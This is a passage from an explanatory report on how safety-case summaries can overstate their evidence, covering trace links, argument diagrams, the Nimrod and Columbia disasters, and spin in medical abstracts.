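Leaving this work until later is defensible, because the design was unfinished and much of the information on testing and operation did not exist yet. But the job gets bigger as engineers write more documents, and ONR had asked more than three years earlier for a method of capturing requirements.

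The head document is harder to defend. The applicant added a section on its new process and disclosed there that it had applied the process to only part of the case. The section did not identify the gap that had made the process necessary or state whether the applicant had closed it, though a short sentence would have been enough. The inspector noticed the omission but accepted it because the head document is high-level. That is hard to reconcile with the expectation that a case should identify its weaknesses clearly.

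ONR's own executive summary has a similar problem. It states that the tracing process is at an early stage and needs further development, but it describes the remaining matters as primarily about site-specific evidence that will become available as the project progresses. Four of the six findings are about the method for managing and tracing requirements, which construction progress alone will not produce. The description may be standard wording, but someone who read only the summary would misunderstand what work remained.

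### Shorter safety cases and the use of AI

Tracing takes effort, and the nuclear industry is under pressure to reduce paperwork. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Review of 2025 followed the work of an independent taskforce that wanted a "fundamental reset" of safety cases to make them simpler and reduce duplication. ONR responded with TAG-001. According to ONR's announcement, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, the aim is to return safety cases to their original purpose as practical documents that companies use to run their plants safely. ONR also planned to update the Safety Assessment Principles later in 2026.

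The change is smaller than a "reset". ONR merged its guides and cut repetition, but it did not fundamentally change the standards it expects of safety cases. The old TAG-051 had 39 pages, and TAG-001 has about 44, though it also covers periodic reviews. The new guide is for inspectors and cannot shorten the cases that companies have already written.

Less duplication should still help the golden thread. In the UK HPR1000 case, the inspector found two design documents that disagreed about which equipment served particular safety functions, which cannot happen if the list exists only once. Cutting references and codes would weaken the thread. A company that wants to save paper could easily make this mistake, because a table of codes looks unnecessary until somebody has to change a piece of equipment, such as a valve.

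TAG-001 contains one new expectation, about artificial intelligence. ONR wants a safety case to be transparent about where and how the company used AI, for example to draft text, compile arguments or carry out safety analysis. The company must also oversee the results. The draft Principles would require a company to tell the reader only where AI had a "substantial influence" over the content or analysis.

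The difference could matter for summaries. Suppose an engineer uses a language model to condense a long analysis into one important paragraph of the head document, then edits it lightly. TAG-001 covers this because it mentions drafting. Under the draft Principles, the company might argue that the model's influence was not substantial, since people did the analysis. Under either version, the declaration warns the reader to be careful but does not show whether the paragraph matches the analysis, so someone still has to compare the two.

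## What a trace link shows and how a summary can still overstate

A reader has to check several things to know whether a summary matches its evidence. A trace link makes the easiest check quick but helps much less with the others.

### Four things a link can establish

Suppose the safety case report for the warship's lifeboat equipment contains the sentence "Sea trials have shown that the winch brake holds a full boat in rough seas", followed by a reference to a trial report. The reference can establish up to four things.

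**Existence.** The reader follows the reference and finds a trial report. This sounds trivial, but it would catch the contractor who cited cancelled trials.

**Version.** The report is the current issue and describes the brake now on the ship. If the contractor changed the brake lining after the trials, the report is genuine but out of date. SCSC asks for "explicit, configured references", which point to a controlled version of a document so that nobody confuses it with an obsolete one.

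To **support** a statement, a report's contents must bear on it. A report on how fast the winch lifts an empty boat would fail this check, even if someone had filed it under "winch trials". SCSC expects authors to justify any difference between the conditions in which the evidence was gathered and the conditions in the claim.

A statement has the right **strength** when the evidence supports it as firmly as the author worded it. Suppose the crew lowered the boat twelve times, with four-fifths of a full load, in waves of up to two metres, and the brake held every time. These tests are good evidence about the brake, but they do not show that it holds a full boat in rough seas.

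Software can check that an item of evidence exists and, for the most part, that it is the right version. *Weaving the Web of Assurance* (Karpati, Gao and Carte, 2026) describes a safety database that stores the location, date, origin and period of validity of each item of evidence. Automatic queries look for gaps in coverage and for expired evidence. The design is experimental, and nobody has validated it on an industrial scale. A person still has to write the explanation of why the evidence is adequate, and another person has to judge it.

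*Safety Case Development* describes how hard it is to keep links consistent and complete across many documents. Without tools, this takes rigorous human review. A reviewer who spends a week confirming that 400 references lead to the right documents probably has little time left to check whether those documents justify what the summary says.

Claims in published safety cases can also lack support. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three safety cases in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). In one, the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol argued that aircraft could safely fly with less vertical distance between them. It claimed there was enough direct evidence that the flight crew training design was valid, but only one of the four premises under this claim was relevant to it. The other three stated that various parts of the training programme had been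 specified, which does not help a reader decide whether the training works. Two-thirds of the flaws the reviewers found in this case were problems of relevance.

### Tracing down and tracing up

All four checks start from a sentence in the summary and trace it to the evidence, so they test only what the author chose to include. Suppose the contractor ran twelve brake trials and the brake slipped in two. The summary accurately describes only the other ten, with a link for each. A reader who follows the links will find ten real, current and relevant reports that fully support what the author wrote.

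To discover the two failures, a reviewer has to trace upward, taking each finding in the trial log and checking how the summary treats it. This is the only systematic way to detect unfavourable findings that the author left out. The summary need not mention every finding. The author may merge several into one sentence or omit some for a good reason, as long as the reviewer can find out which findings the author merged and which they omitted.

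Upward tracing depends on a complete list of findings, preferably one made before anyone knew the results. If the engineers numbered the trials in advance, a missing trial leaves a gap in the numbers. If they wrote up only the trials that went well, the reviewer cannot trace the others. So it mattered that the UK HPR1000 applicant gave ONR a list of every document in its case, including those it did not plan to submit.

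The list should also include possibilities that people considered and rejected. Greenwell and colleagues examined several cases, including one for a Swiss underground store for radioactive waste. This case described how a panel of experts had chosen which uncertain scenarios to analyse. The reviewers wanted it to name some of the scenarios that experts had suggested but the panel had excluded, and to explain why. Without this information, a reader can check every scenario in the case and not learn that an expert was worried about a different one.

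Honest authors need this check as well. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An author with this bias may sincerely attribute the two brake slips to flaws in the trials and not count them as evidence against the brakes.

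The drawback is the amount of work, because a summary may contain fifty sentences while the evidence contains thousands of findings. A reviewer can reduce the work by sampling findings at random, or by starting with the failed tests and open items, where an omission would do the most damage.

### How argument diagrams record links

Many safety cases record their links in a diagram. One notation for these diagrams, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), has boxes for claims, evidence, assumptions, justifications and context. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the current version. The main alternative, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), uses the three terms in its name for the parts of its diagrams.

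Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, gives a small GSN example. The top claim is that a control system is safe. A claim under it is that the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced every identified hazard. This divides into three claims: the first hazard has been eliminated, the second has a probability below one in a million per year, and the third below one in a thousand per year. Boxes at the bottom refer to a fault tree analysis, which calculates how component failures combine, and to formal verification, a mathematical check of the design. Boxes at the side refer to the documents that list the hazards and set the targets.

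*Tool support for assurance case development* (2022) describes such a diagram as a "visual index" into the reasoning and evidence. The index helps a reader find both, but either may still be wrong. In Kelly's example, the evidence box contains only the words "Fault Tree Analysis", with no result, date or version.

*Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* points out that basic GSN also gives authors no way to show how confident they are in a claim, or how strongly they think an item of evidence supports it. A sound formal proof that an algorithm is correct is stronger support than a set of test results, but both appear as ordinary evidence boxes.

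Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011) proposed two separate arguments, a safety argument for how the system controls its hazards and a confidence argument for why the reader should trust the evidence and reasoning in the safety argument. Separating them makes each one clearer, but a summary of only the safety argument will leave out most of the reasons for doubt.

Qualifiers can disappear in a similar way. GSN puts many of them in context boxes, which connect a short phrase in a claim to details held elsewhere. An author who summarizes the top-level claim in a sentence can easily forget the context box beside it. Graydon, in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, also found that the definitions of these boxes are ambiguous, so readers who understand them differently may have misplaced confidence in the system.

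Two of the traps on Kelly's list, which ONR reprints, concern diagrams like these. One is the "approximation to the truth", in which the authors ignore the rough edges of the situation. His example is the claim about mitigated hazards that simply cites the hazard log. The log exists, is current and covers the right subject, so the link passes the first three checks. It fails on strength because some of the mitigations are much less certain than the claim implies.

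Kelly's other trap is the "illusion of pictures". Elaborate, coloured diagrams full of hyperlinks make both authors and readers overconfident, although the number of boxes is no guide to the quality of the argument. The hyperlinks may be the most misleading part, because opening a linked document confirms only that it exists, yet feels like verification.

### Do diagrams help readers find flaws?

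Engineers adopted these notations partly to make safety cases easier to review critically. The few experiments on whether they help were small and tested related methods rather than GSN itself.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues (2004) tested the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme for laying out arguments, on which both GSN and CAE build. Toulmin divided an argument into the claim, the grounds for it, a rule that connects the two, backing for the rule, a qualifier and a rebuttal, which states the exceptions. The researchers prepared two articles that looked reasonable but had serious flaws. One argued that better health care in the United States could also be cheaper, and the other that the Saudi monarchy would fall within ten years. Twenty-two people each read one article and rated its soundness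 on a five-point scale. They then learned the scheme, used it to lay out the article's argument and rated the article again.

Ratings of the health care article fell by an average of 0.6 points, which suggests that the exercise helped people notice its weaknesses. Ratings of the Saudi article did not change significantly. The health care result is weak because it only narrowly reached statistical significance and there was no control group, so a second careful reading might have worked just as well.

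When participants laid out the argument of the Saudi article, one listed a single ground and another listed 22. The researchers had deliberately left rebuttals out of both articles, yet nine of the ten people who laid out the Saudi argument wrote down at least one. Some may have been adding their own objections. Anyone who saw only the layout could have concluded that the original author had considered those rebuttals. A diagram made from a safety case can likewise make the case look more thorough than it is.

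The reviews by Greenwell and colleagues show how much one reader can miss, although they were not an experiment on notation. Two of the researchers independently examined nine pages of GSN from the Eurocontrol case and found 29 flaws between them. Sixteen were of one type, mostly the same faulty inference repeated, which one reviewer stopped marking after the first few times. Each of the other 13 flaws was marked by only one of the two reviewers.

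Fourteen flaws were found in a second case, which used GSN, and only two in the Swiss waste case, which was in prose. This does not show that prose produces better arguments, because the systems and authors were different and GSN's diagrams may have made the flaws easier to see.

*On the Visualisation of Argumentation Graphs to Support Text Interpretation* (2023) reports that more participants preferred graphs of an argument than preferred plain text, and that the graphs lowered most measures of workload. But an argument that is easier to follow may also be easier to believe, so we can infer little from these results about whether readers find more errors.

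To test this directly, researchers would plant errors in a sound safety case, give half the reviewers the diagram and the other half the same argument in prose, and count the errors each group found. None of these studies did that, so both Kelly's warning about pictures and the belief that pictures help are still practitioners' judgements.

Language models could serve as extra reviewers. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports on four models that reviewed GSN cases. The models could detect and describe some problems, but they sometimes hallucinated or wrote reviews too generic to be useful, so the paper recommends keeping a human reviewer. The two best, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT 4.1, are now well behind current models, which may do better.

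### The forms of overstatement

Overstatement takes seven common forms.

| Form | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | Leaves out a stated limit on a finding | "The brake held in waves of up to two metres" becomes "The brake holds at sea" |
| Widened scope | Applies a finding to things nobody examined | "This ship's brake passed" becomes "The fleet's brakes are safe" |
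| Open item shown as closed | Presents unfinished work as finished | "We are investigating brake wear" becomes "We have dealt with brake wear" |
| Selective reporting | Includes the favourable findings and omits the others | "The brake held ten times and slipped twice" becomes "The brake held in trials 1 to 10" |
| Outdated evidence | Relies on a finding that no longer applies | "The old lining passed" becomes "The brake has passed its trials" |
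| No evidence of harm presented as evidence of no harm | Treats a lack of reports as proof of safety | "We have no injury reports" becomes "The winch causes no injuries" |
| Confidence lost in aggregation | Ignores how small doubts add up | "We are 95% sure of each of ten claims" becomes "We are 95% sure of all ten" |

Different forms of overstatement often occur together. The shortened claim about nuclear fuel, for example, drops a qualifier and widens the scope. Medical researchers call similar distortions in journal abstracts "spin".

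Different checks catch different kinds of overstatement. The version check finds outdated evidence. The strength check finds dropped qualifiers, widened scope and most cases where open items are shown as closed. Finding selective reporting requires tracing upward from the evidence to the summary. Confidence lost in aggregation is harder to find because every individual link can be correct when the mistake is in the sentence that combines the evidence.

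Greenwell and colleagues compiled a longer list of 33 fallacies in safety arguments, including omitting key evidence and using unrepresentative samples. They excluded deliberate deception, which they assumed safety arguments do not contain, and wishful thinking, which they thought very unlikely to appear explicitly. Excluding wishful thinking is fair for the argument itself, since no engineer writes that a brake is safe because they need it to be. But wishful thinking can affect which findings a summary includes and how it words them, and checking the summary against a list of logical errors will not reveal this.

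A lack of evidence of harm is sometimes good evidence of safety. In the Swiss case, one reviewer at first marked a passage as arguing from ignorance (treating a claim as true because nobody has shown it to be false), but the two reviewers later agreed that the reasoning was sound. How much a clean result proves depends on how hard people looked for a problem, and can be calculated for simple tests.

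### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose an AI developer sends a model 300 dangerous requests, and the model refuses every one. In the summary, the developer writes that the model refuses dangerous requests, with a link to the results. The model could still comply with some dangerous requests, and the summary doesn't include an estimate of how often.

If the model's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 4.9%, so by the usual 95% standard, a perfect score lets the developer rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. A model that fails once in 200 times still has a 22% chance of a perfect score.

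When a model passes every test, dividing three by the number of tests gives a rough upper limit on its failure rate. For 300 tests, that limit is 1%. If users send the model 100,000 dangerous requests a day, a 1% failure rate means 1,000 harmful answers a day, which few readers would guess from "the model refuses dangerous requests". An accurate sentence would be "The model refused all 300 test requests, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%".

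The shortcut also shows why engineers cannot rely on testing alone for very rare events. To show from operating experience that a hazard occurs less than once in a million years, as in Kelly's example, a company would need about three million years without the hazard, added up over all its machines. Engineers instead calculate such figures from the failure rates of components, so the summary also depends on the assumptions in the calculation.

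The 1% figure holds only if the tests are representative of real use. Users who want a dangerous answer will rephrase a request after a refusal, perhaps dozens of times. If the developer sent each request once, the calculation does not apply to those users. Three hundred slight variations on one request are also much weaker evidence than 300 different requests.

Selective reporting invalidates the calculation. Suppose the developer tests twenty versions of the model, each with a true failure rate of 1%. There is about a 63% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. If the developer releases that version and reports only its result, the link will lead to a genuine set of 300 refusals. A reader needs to know about the other nineteen sets of results to see that the perfect score was probably luck.

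### Ten claims at 95% each

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) explains that safety arguments are mostly inductive, so the evidence makes their claims probable rather than certain. An overall conclusion has to account for the doubt in every claim.

Suppose a system is safe only if ten claims are all true, and the engineers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60% (0.95^10), so the engineers can be no more confident than that in the system's safety.

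In practice, the claims are rarely independent, and often nobody knows how they are related. The calculation then gives a range:

- At best, the doubts overlap completely. All ten claims might depend on one computer code that has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the code is right, every claim is true, so the joint confidence is 95%.
- At worst, the doubts never overlap, and any failure affects only one claim. The ten doubts of 5% then add up to 50%, which leaves a joint confidence of 50%.

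If the engineers don't know how the claims depend on each other, they can say only that confidence in the conclusion is between 50% and 95%. To guarantee 95% confidence in the conclusion, they would need about 99.5% confidence in each claim.

A tree diagram is a poor guide to where in this range the truth lies. Karpati and colleagues complain that trees force connected information into separate branches, which can hide important dependencies and make a case look more complete than it is. Ten branches look like ten separate supports even when they all rely on the same computer code. A reader also has to know whether the claim depends on all ten items. If a proof and a set of tests each support the same claim independently, having both makes the claim more certain.

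The calculation assumes that the ten claims together are enough to make the system safe. Another Eurocontrol study in the sample of Greenwell and colleagues included an argument that a large airspace was safe because each region within it was safe. The argument omitted the handover of aircraft from a controller in one region to a controller in the next, and both reviewers noticed this. Even complete certainty that every region was safe would not have justified the conclusion without a claim about the handovers.

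Many safety cases attach no percentages to their claims, and a figure of 95% for an engineer's judgement may be little better than a guess. But an author who describes ten claims as "well supported" and the conclusion as "well supported" too has made the same mistake without figures. The author should at least identify the weakest claims and any assumption that several of them share.

### What a summary may leave out

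One objection is that every summary must omit something, so if leaving out a limit or a failed test counts as overstatement, an author can avoid overstating only by reproducing the whole safety case.

Including everything would not solve the problem. Greenwell and colleagues list the "verbose argument" as a fallacy because a large amount of irrelevant material can distract readers from a weak claim. A hundred accurate pages about the winch motor would make the two brake failures harder to find.

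A more reasonable test is whether the omitted fact would change a competent reader's decision. The name of the company that painted the winch would not, but the two trials in which the brake slipped almost certainly would, since an official would want to know the cause before approving the equipment. The importance of the two-metre wave limit depends on the use, since it hardly matters for a boat that stays in harbour but is essential for a warship in the North Atlantic.

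"Decision" has to include any conditions on approval, as well as yes or no. A reader who would still approve the equipment, but only in calm weather or after another trial, has made a different decision. A "competent" reader understands what such facts imply, even without having seen the evidence. If the summary is for board members who lack that understanding, the author has to include the fact and explain why it matters.

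The author should also apply the test to the omitted facts together. Six minor problems with the brake might each seem too small to mention, but a reader who saw all six would suspect that something was wrong with the design.

The test's weakness is that the author usually applies it, and an author convinced that the system is safe will sincerely believe that no omitted fact could change anyone's mind. An independent reviewer with the full list of findings can apply it more fairly. If the two disagree about whether a fact matters, that is a good reason to include it, since at least one competent reader thinks it does.

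## Nimrod and Columbia: decisions made on summaries that hid open questions

In 2004, the aerospace company BAE Systems handed over its part of a safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, with 40% of the hazards still open. It did not disclose this to the Ministry of Defence's project team, which signed off the work. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

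NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven in February 2003. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers studied whether a piece of foam had damaged it during launch, and managers relied on a summary that made the study's main weakness easy to miss. Official inquiries into the Nimrod and Columbia disasters found many causes besides the summaries, so it is unclear how much difference better summaries would have made.

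### The Nimrod's fire hazard

The Nimrod was derived from the De Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. Three design decisions over about twenty years brought its fuel close to a source of heat. Around 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted a hot-air pipe called the cross-feed duct. British Aerospace added a second hot-air duct in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. The ducts ran through a bay beside a fuel tank. If the tank overflowed during refuelling, or a coupling leaked, fuel could reach a pipe at around 400 degrees.

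The aircraft that crashed, XV230, had been the first Nimrod to enter service. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes the crash as the largest loss of British service lives in a single incident in a theatre of war since the Falklands in 1982. Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so the RAF's Board of Inquiry had to work from photographs and recovered recording equipment.

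Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), in which Haddon-Cave wrote that there could be no doubt that the hot-air duct was the ignition source. He was less sure where the fuel came from, but thought an overflow during refuelling most likely and a leaking coupling next most likely.

### From the hazard log to the signatures

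Safety cases became compulsory for British military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod case, and the Ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

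BAE Systems was supposed to identify the hazards and assess each one. When it stopped, it had left 40% of them "Open", meaning they still needed work, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning they had no risk category. At least one hazard was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, the company had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

The hazard in both groups was H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct. BAE Systems had not properly assessed it.

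At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task properly and they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company had deliberately not disclosed how much was open or unclassified. He held three of its managers primarily responsible.

The customer could have found the open questions by reading BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave criticised the project team for not reading them carefully, and QinetiQ for signing without having read any of them. QinetiQ had sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, who asked no intelligent questions. Slides on independent safety advisers from the IET (2012), a British engineering institution, cite two of the review's explanations for QinetiQ's conduct, which were that QinetiQ had a tense relationship with the project team and was anxious not to lose business.

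Reading the documents might not have required much expertise. Hugh Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the wing commander who signed off the Nimrod case with the officers who inspected a butcher's shop before a food-poisoning outbreak. The inspectors missed physically impossible cooling times for meat in the butcher's written safety plan, an error they could have spotted without opening any other record.

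In the third phase, the project team "sentenced" the outstanding hazards, deciding how serious each risk was and what to do about it. It classified H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave found that the team had sentenced the risks on an inadequate and unrealistic basis, and that H73 was plainly not tolerable.

| Handover | What the next people were led to believe | What a check would have found |
|---|---|---|
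| BAE Systems to the project team and QinetiQ | The work was complete and ready to sign | 40% of hazards open and 30% unclassified |
| QinetiQ to the project team | An independent adviser was satisfied | The adviser had read none of the reports |
| Project team to anyone relying on the finished case | H73 was tolerable | No adequate assessment behind that category |

### Where a check of the hazard log would have worked

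At the 2004 meetings, BAE Systems presented open items as closed and reported selectively. Counting the entries in the hazard log by status would have revealed both problems, probably within an hour, and required no knowledge of hot-air ducts. The project team's representative could have asked how many hazards were still open and requested the list.

That check would have worked less well a year later, because the project team had by then classified H73 as tolerable and it no longer stood out as unclassified. A reviewer would have had to find the reasoning behind the new category and judge whether it was sound, which takes much more time and an engineer who knows the aircraft. The 2004 handover was therefore the best opportunity to find the gap in the analysis easily.

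The people involved also overstated what the Nimrod's record proved. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. But 30 years without a catastrophic fire of this kind is weak evidence. By the rule of three (three divided by the number of years without a fire), it gives an upper limit of about one such fire every ten years across the fleet. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old in 2004, so for the aircraft as it then was, the record could not rule out a fire every five years.

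Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that future flying would resemble past flying. In a 2013 speech, *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, Haddon-Cave pointed out that the RAF had used its Nimrods heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, while the ageing fleet was becoming harder to maintain. There had also been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and in November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The safety case was still unfinished then, so the project team had time to reconsider H73.

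### The replies

BAE Systems apologised the day after the review came out. Its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) acknowledged failings in how the company had applied its internal processes between 2001 and 2004 and accepted full responsibility for them. This admission is narrower than Haddon-Cave's charge that the company deliberately withheld information from its customer.

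The company also maintained that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", in a statement quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This claim has some merit, since the wreckage was gone and the coroner had favoured a different source of fuel from Haddon-Cave's. But it does not answer the criticism of the handover, because the hazards were open in 2004 regardless of what later caused XV230 to crash.

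QinetiQ promised to learn from the review but wanted time to digest it before replying in detail. According to WiredGov, the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised for the mistakes and accepted that Haddon-Cave had identified "key areas where we have failed in our duty". Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that people had made mistakes in a hazard assessment that could have identified the fault. According to Army Technology, he said that having fuel couplings and a hot-air pipe in the same compartment was a "fundamental design flaw".

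### Haddon-Cave's list of shortcomings

Haddon-Cave thought the problems extended well beyond one aircraft. The shortcomings that ONR reprints from his review also include excessive length, obscure language, too little input from the people who operate the equipment, and audits that examine only the process. He also objected to what he called "archaeology". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the Nimrod engineers had collected old design documents instead of analysing the aircraft afresh.

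He recommended bringing safety cases in-house and renaming them "Risk Cases". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* describes his six principles for them, which form the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

These are sensible responses to a safety case that its own customer did not read carefully. But a succinct, accessible report can still leave out open hazards. Bringing the work in-house does not guarantee good judgement either, since the Ministry's own team classified H73 as tolerable. The new name did not last, and the Ministry still writes safety cases.

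### The foam strike on Columbia

In his review, Haddon-Cave compared the Nimrod with Columbia and thought one feature they shared was "PowerPoint engineering", the use of slides in place of proper technical reports.

About 82 seconds after Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its 2003 report that the foam had breached the heat protection on the wing's leading edge. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got into the wing and the shuttle broke up.

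Foam had come off on earlier flights, in violation of the design requirements. NASA's managers had begun to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem that could slow preparations for a shuttle's next flight. A large piece had struck a shuttle on a mission only months earlier. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the deadline for completing a section of the International Space Station had encouraged managers to keep flying.

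Engineers from NASA and two contractors, Boeing and United Space Alliance, assessed the new strike while Columbia was in orbit. They used Crater, a program that estimates how deeply debris will cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Some of Crater's results suggested that the foam could have gone right through a tile. The engineers discounted these results because Crater usually predicted more damage than tests produced.

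The engineers presented their work to managers on slides. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced one slide with a critique by Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of information. The slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", so a hurried reader would conclude that the damage was probably less than predicted. At the bottom, in smaller type, the engineers noted that the foam was well outside the range of the test data. They gave its volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 for the test pieces.

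On those figures, the foam was 640 times larger than anything in the tests, though later analysis reduced this to about 400 times. Crater tended to overestimate damage from small pieces, but that was poor evidence of how it would perform on a piece that size. The slide also concerned tiles, whereas the fatal hole was in a leading-edge panel, which was made of a different material.

The slide's title claimed more than the evidence supported, and the last lines undermined it. The engineers did not hide anything. Each line on the slide was defensible, and a reference to the test data would have led to real, relevant tests.

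The message became simpler as it moved upwards. On 24 January, a manager who had heard the engineers' briefing summarised it aloud to the Mission Management Team, which was in charge of the flight. He said that there was considerable uncertainty about the foam's size and where it had hit, and that nobody had found a threat to the safety of the flight yet. The chair restated this as no threat to the flight, with perhaps some extra repairs after landing. By dropping the "yet", the chair treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence that there was none.

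### What a better summary could have changed

Haddon-Cave wrote that if the people who prepared the Nimrod safety case had used proper skill and care, they would have identified and dealt with the fire risks, and XV230 would not have been lost. This claim is about the whole safety case, not just its summary, since an honest summary of bad analysis would still have left the proper analysis undone.

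If BAE Systems had told the 2004 meetings that it had left 40% of the hazards open, including a possible catastrophic fire (H73), the project team would have found it much harder to sign. The team might have insisted on a proper assessment, and anyone who examined the bay could have seen a hot pipe near fuel couplings. About two years remained in which to change the design or restrict in-flight refuelling. The finding that BAE Systems lulled the customer into a false sense of security also suggests that a truthful account would have had some effect.

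An accurate report in 2004 would probably have delayed the signatures, but it is much less certain that it would have saved the aircraft. The main reason for doubt is that the project team still got H73 wrong when it later dealt with the outstanding risks, by which time it must have learned that at least some were unresolved. The duct rupture on XV227 was a more vivid warning than any summary, yet even that did not prompt the team to correct the mistake.

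The timing is even stronger evidence against the idea that a slide doomed Columbia. The day after launch, engineers who had seen the film suspected damage and wanted pictures of the wing from orbit. According to the text of the board's report carried by Spaceflight Now, before any analysis had started, managers officially shared their belief that the strike posed no safety issue. The slide therefore cannot have caused that belief and at most failed to change it.

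A clearer slide title, such as "We have no test data for foam this large", might have given managers a reason to ask for pictures of the wing. If those had shown the hole, the crew would have had some chance. A NASA study for the board concluded that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been challenging but feasible if managers had recognised the damage early in the flight. By 24 January, Columbia had already been in orbit for eight days, so even a perfect briefing that day would have left less time for a rescue.

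Both inquiries gave heavy weight to organisational causes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered the management of the shuttle programme as much a cause of the accident as the foam. NASA's safety staff, who were meant to act as a check on the programme, stayed silent. At the Ministry of Defence, the organisation responsible for supporting aircraft in service was under pressure to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave wrote in chapter 13 of *The Nimrod Review* that safety and airworthiness "slipped off the top of the agenda". A better summary does not fix a shortage of engineers or a contractor's reluctance to displease its customer.

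Hindsight also makes the summaries look more important. Investigators worked backwards from each disaster to the overlooked log entry or the line at the bottom of the slide. They did not examine comparable safety cases with many open hazards whose aircraft never crashed, or misleading slides about strikes that turned out to be harmless, so the two accidents cannot show how often a hidden open item leads to harm.

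The case for checking the summary holds without that figure, because counting the open hazards would have taken an hour, whereas the Nimrod safety case took about four years. But the count would have been useful only if someone wanted to know it. QinetiQ's representatives signed without reading any of the reports, so an accurate count on page one would not have helped them.

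## How other fields check summaries and what the checks achieve

Safety engineers have hardly measured whether any rule keeps a summary accurate, but medical journals have run randomised trials on the question. A research article resembles a small safety case, with a long body of evidence and a short abstract that many doctors read instead. Climate scientists and American intelligence agencies also tightened their rules for summaries after embarrassing errors, but have tested the results much less.

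### Abstracts that disagree with their articles

Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999), in *Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles*, took 44 articles from each of six leading general medical journals. An examiner looked in each article for the source of every piece of information in its abstract. An abstract was deficient if any figure in it differed from the article's or was missing from the article. Overall, 104 of 264 abstracts (39%) were deficient, and the rate ranged from 18% to 68% across the journals. A second examiner rechecked 42 of the articles and agreed with the first on 38, so the count is fairly reliable.

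Many of the discrepancies were trivial. One abstract reported 42 consecutive patients, but there had been 44, two of whom declined to take part. Another gave 15-year survival from a blood disease as 48%, but the article gave it as 58%. Neither mistake obviously helped its authors, so carelessness probably explains many of the discrepancies. Other fields may do better. *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* includes a survey of psychology journals in which 13% of abstracts were deficient by a similar definition.

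Pitkin and colleagues traced information only from the abstract to the article. They acknowledged that they had not tried to answer an equally important question: whether the abstract included the important information in the article.

References in medical articles are unreliable too. *Technical editing of research reports in biomedical journals* (Wager and Middleton, 2021) found median error rates of 38% for citations and 20% for quotations across studies of reference accuracy. A citation error is a mistake in the reference itself, such as a wrong page number, and software can catch most of these. A quotation error is more serious because it misrepresents the source, so the link works but the source does not support the sentence.

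### What spin does to readers

An abstract can also mislead even when every number in it is correct. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) studied 72 reports of trials that had failed to show a clear benefit on their primary outcome, the measure chosen as the main test of the treatment. They selected these from 616 trial reports published in December 2006. They defined spin as reporting that highlights a benefit anyway or distracts the reader from the disappointing result, whatever the author's motive.

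The conclusions of 58% of those abstracts contained spin, and 24% discussed only how well the treatment worked. The main-text conclusions of 50% of the articles also contained spin. A checker who compared the two sets of conclusions would often have found that they agreed, because the authors had spun both. Spin was less common in the main-text results sections (29% of articles), so a checker should compare the abstract with the results.

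Spin is still common. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) counts it in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. The most common form was optimistic language about poor results, such as calling them "encouraging". The overall rate is lower than the earlier one, but the two counts cover different kinds of trial, so the difference is not evidence that spin has declined since 2006.

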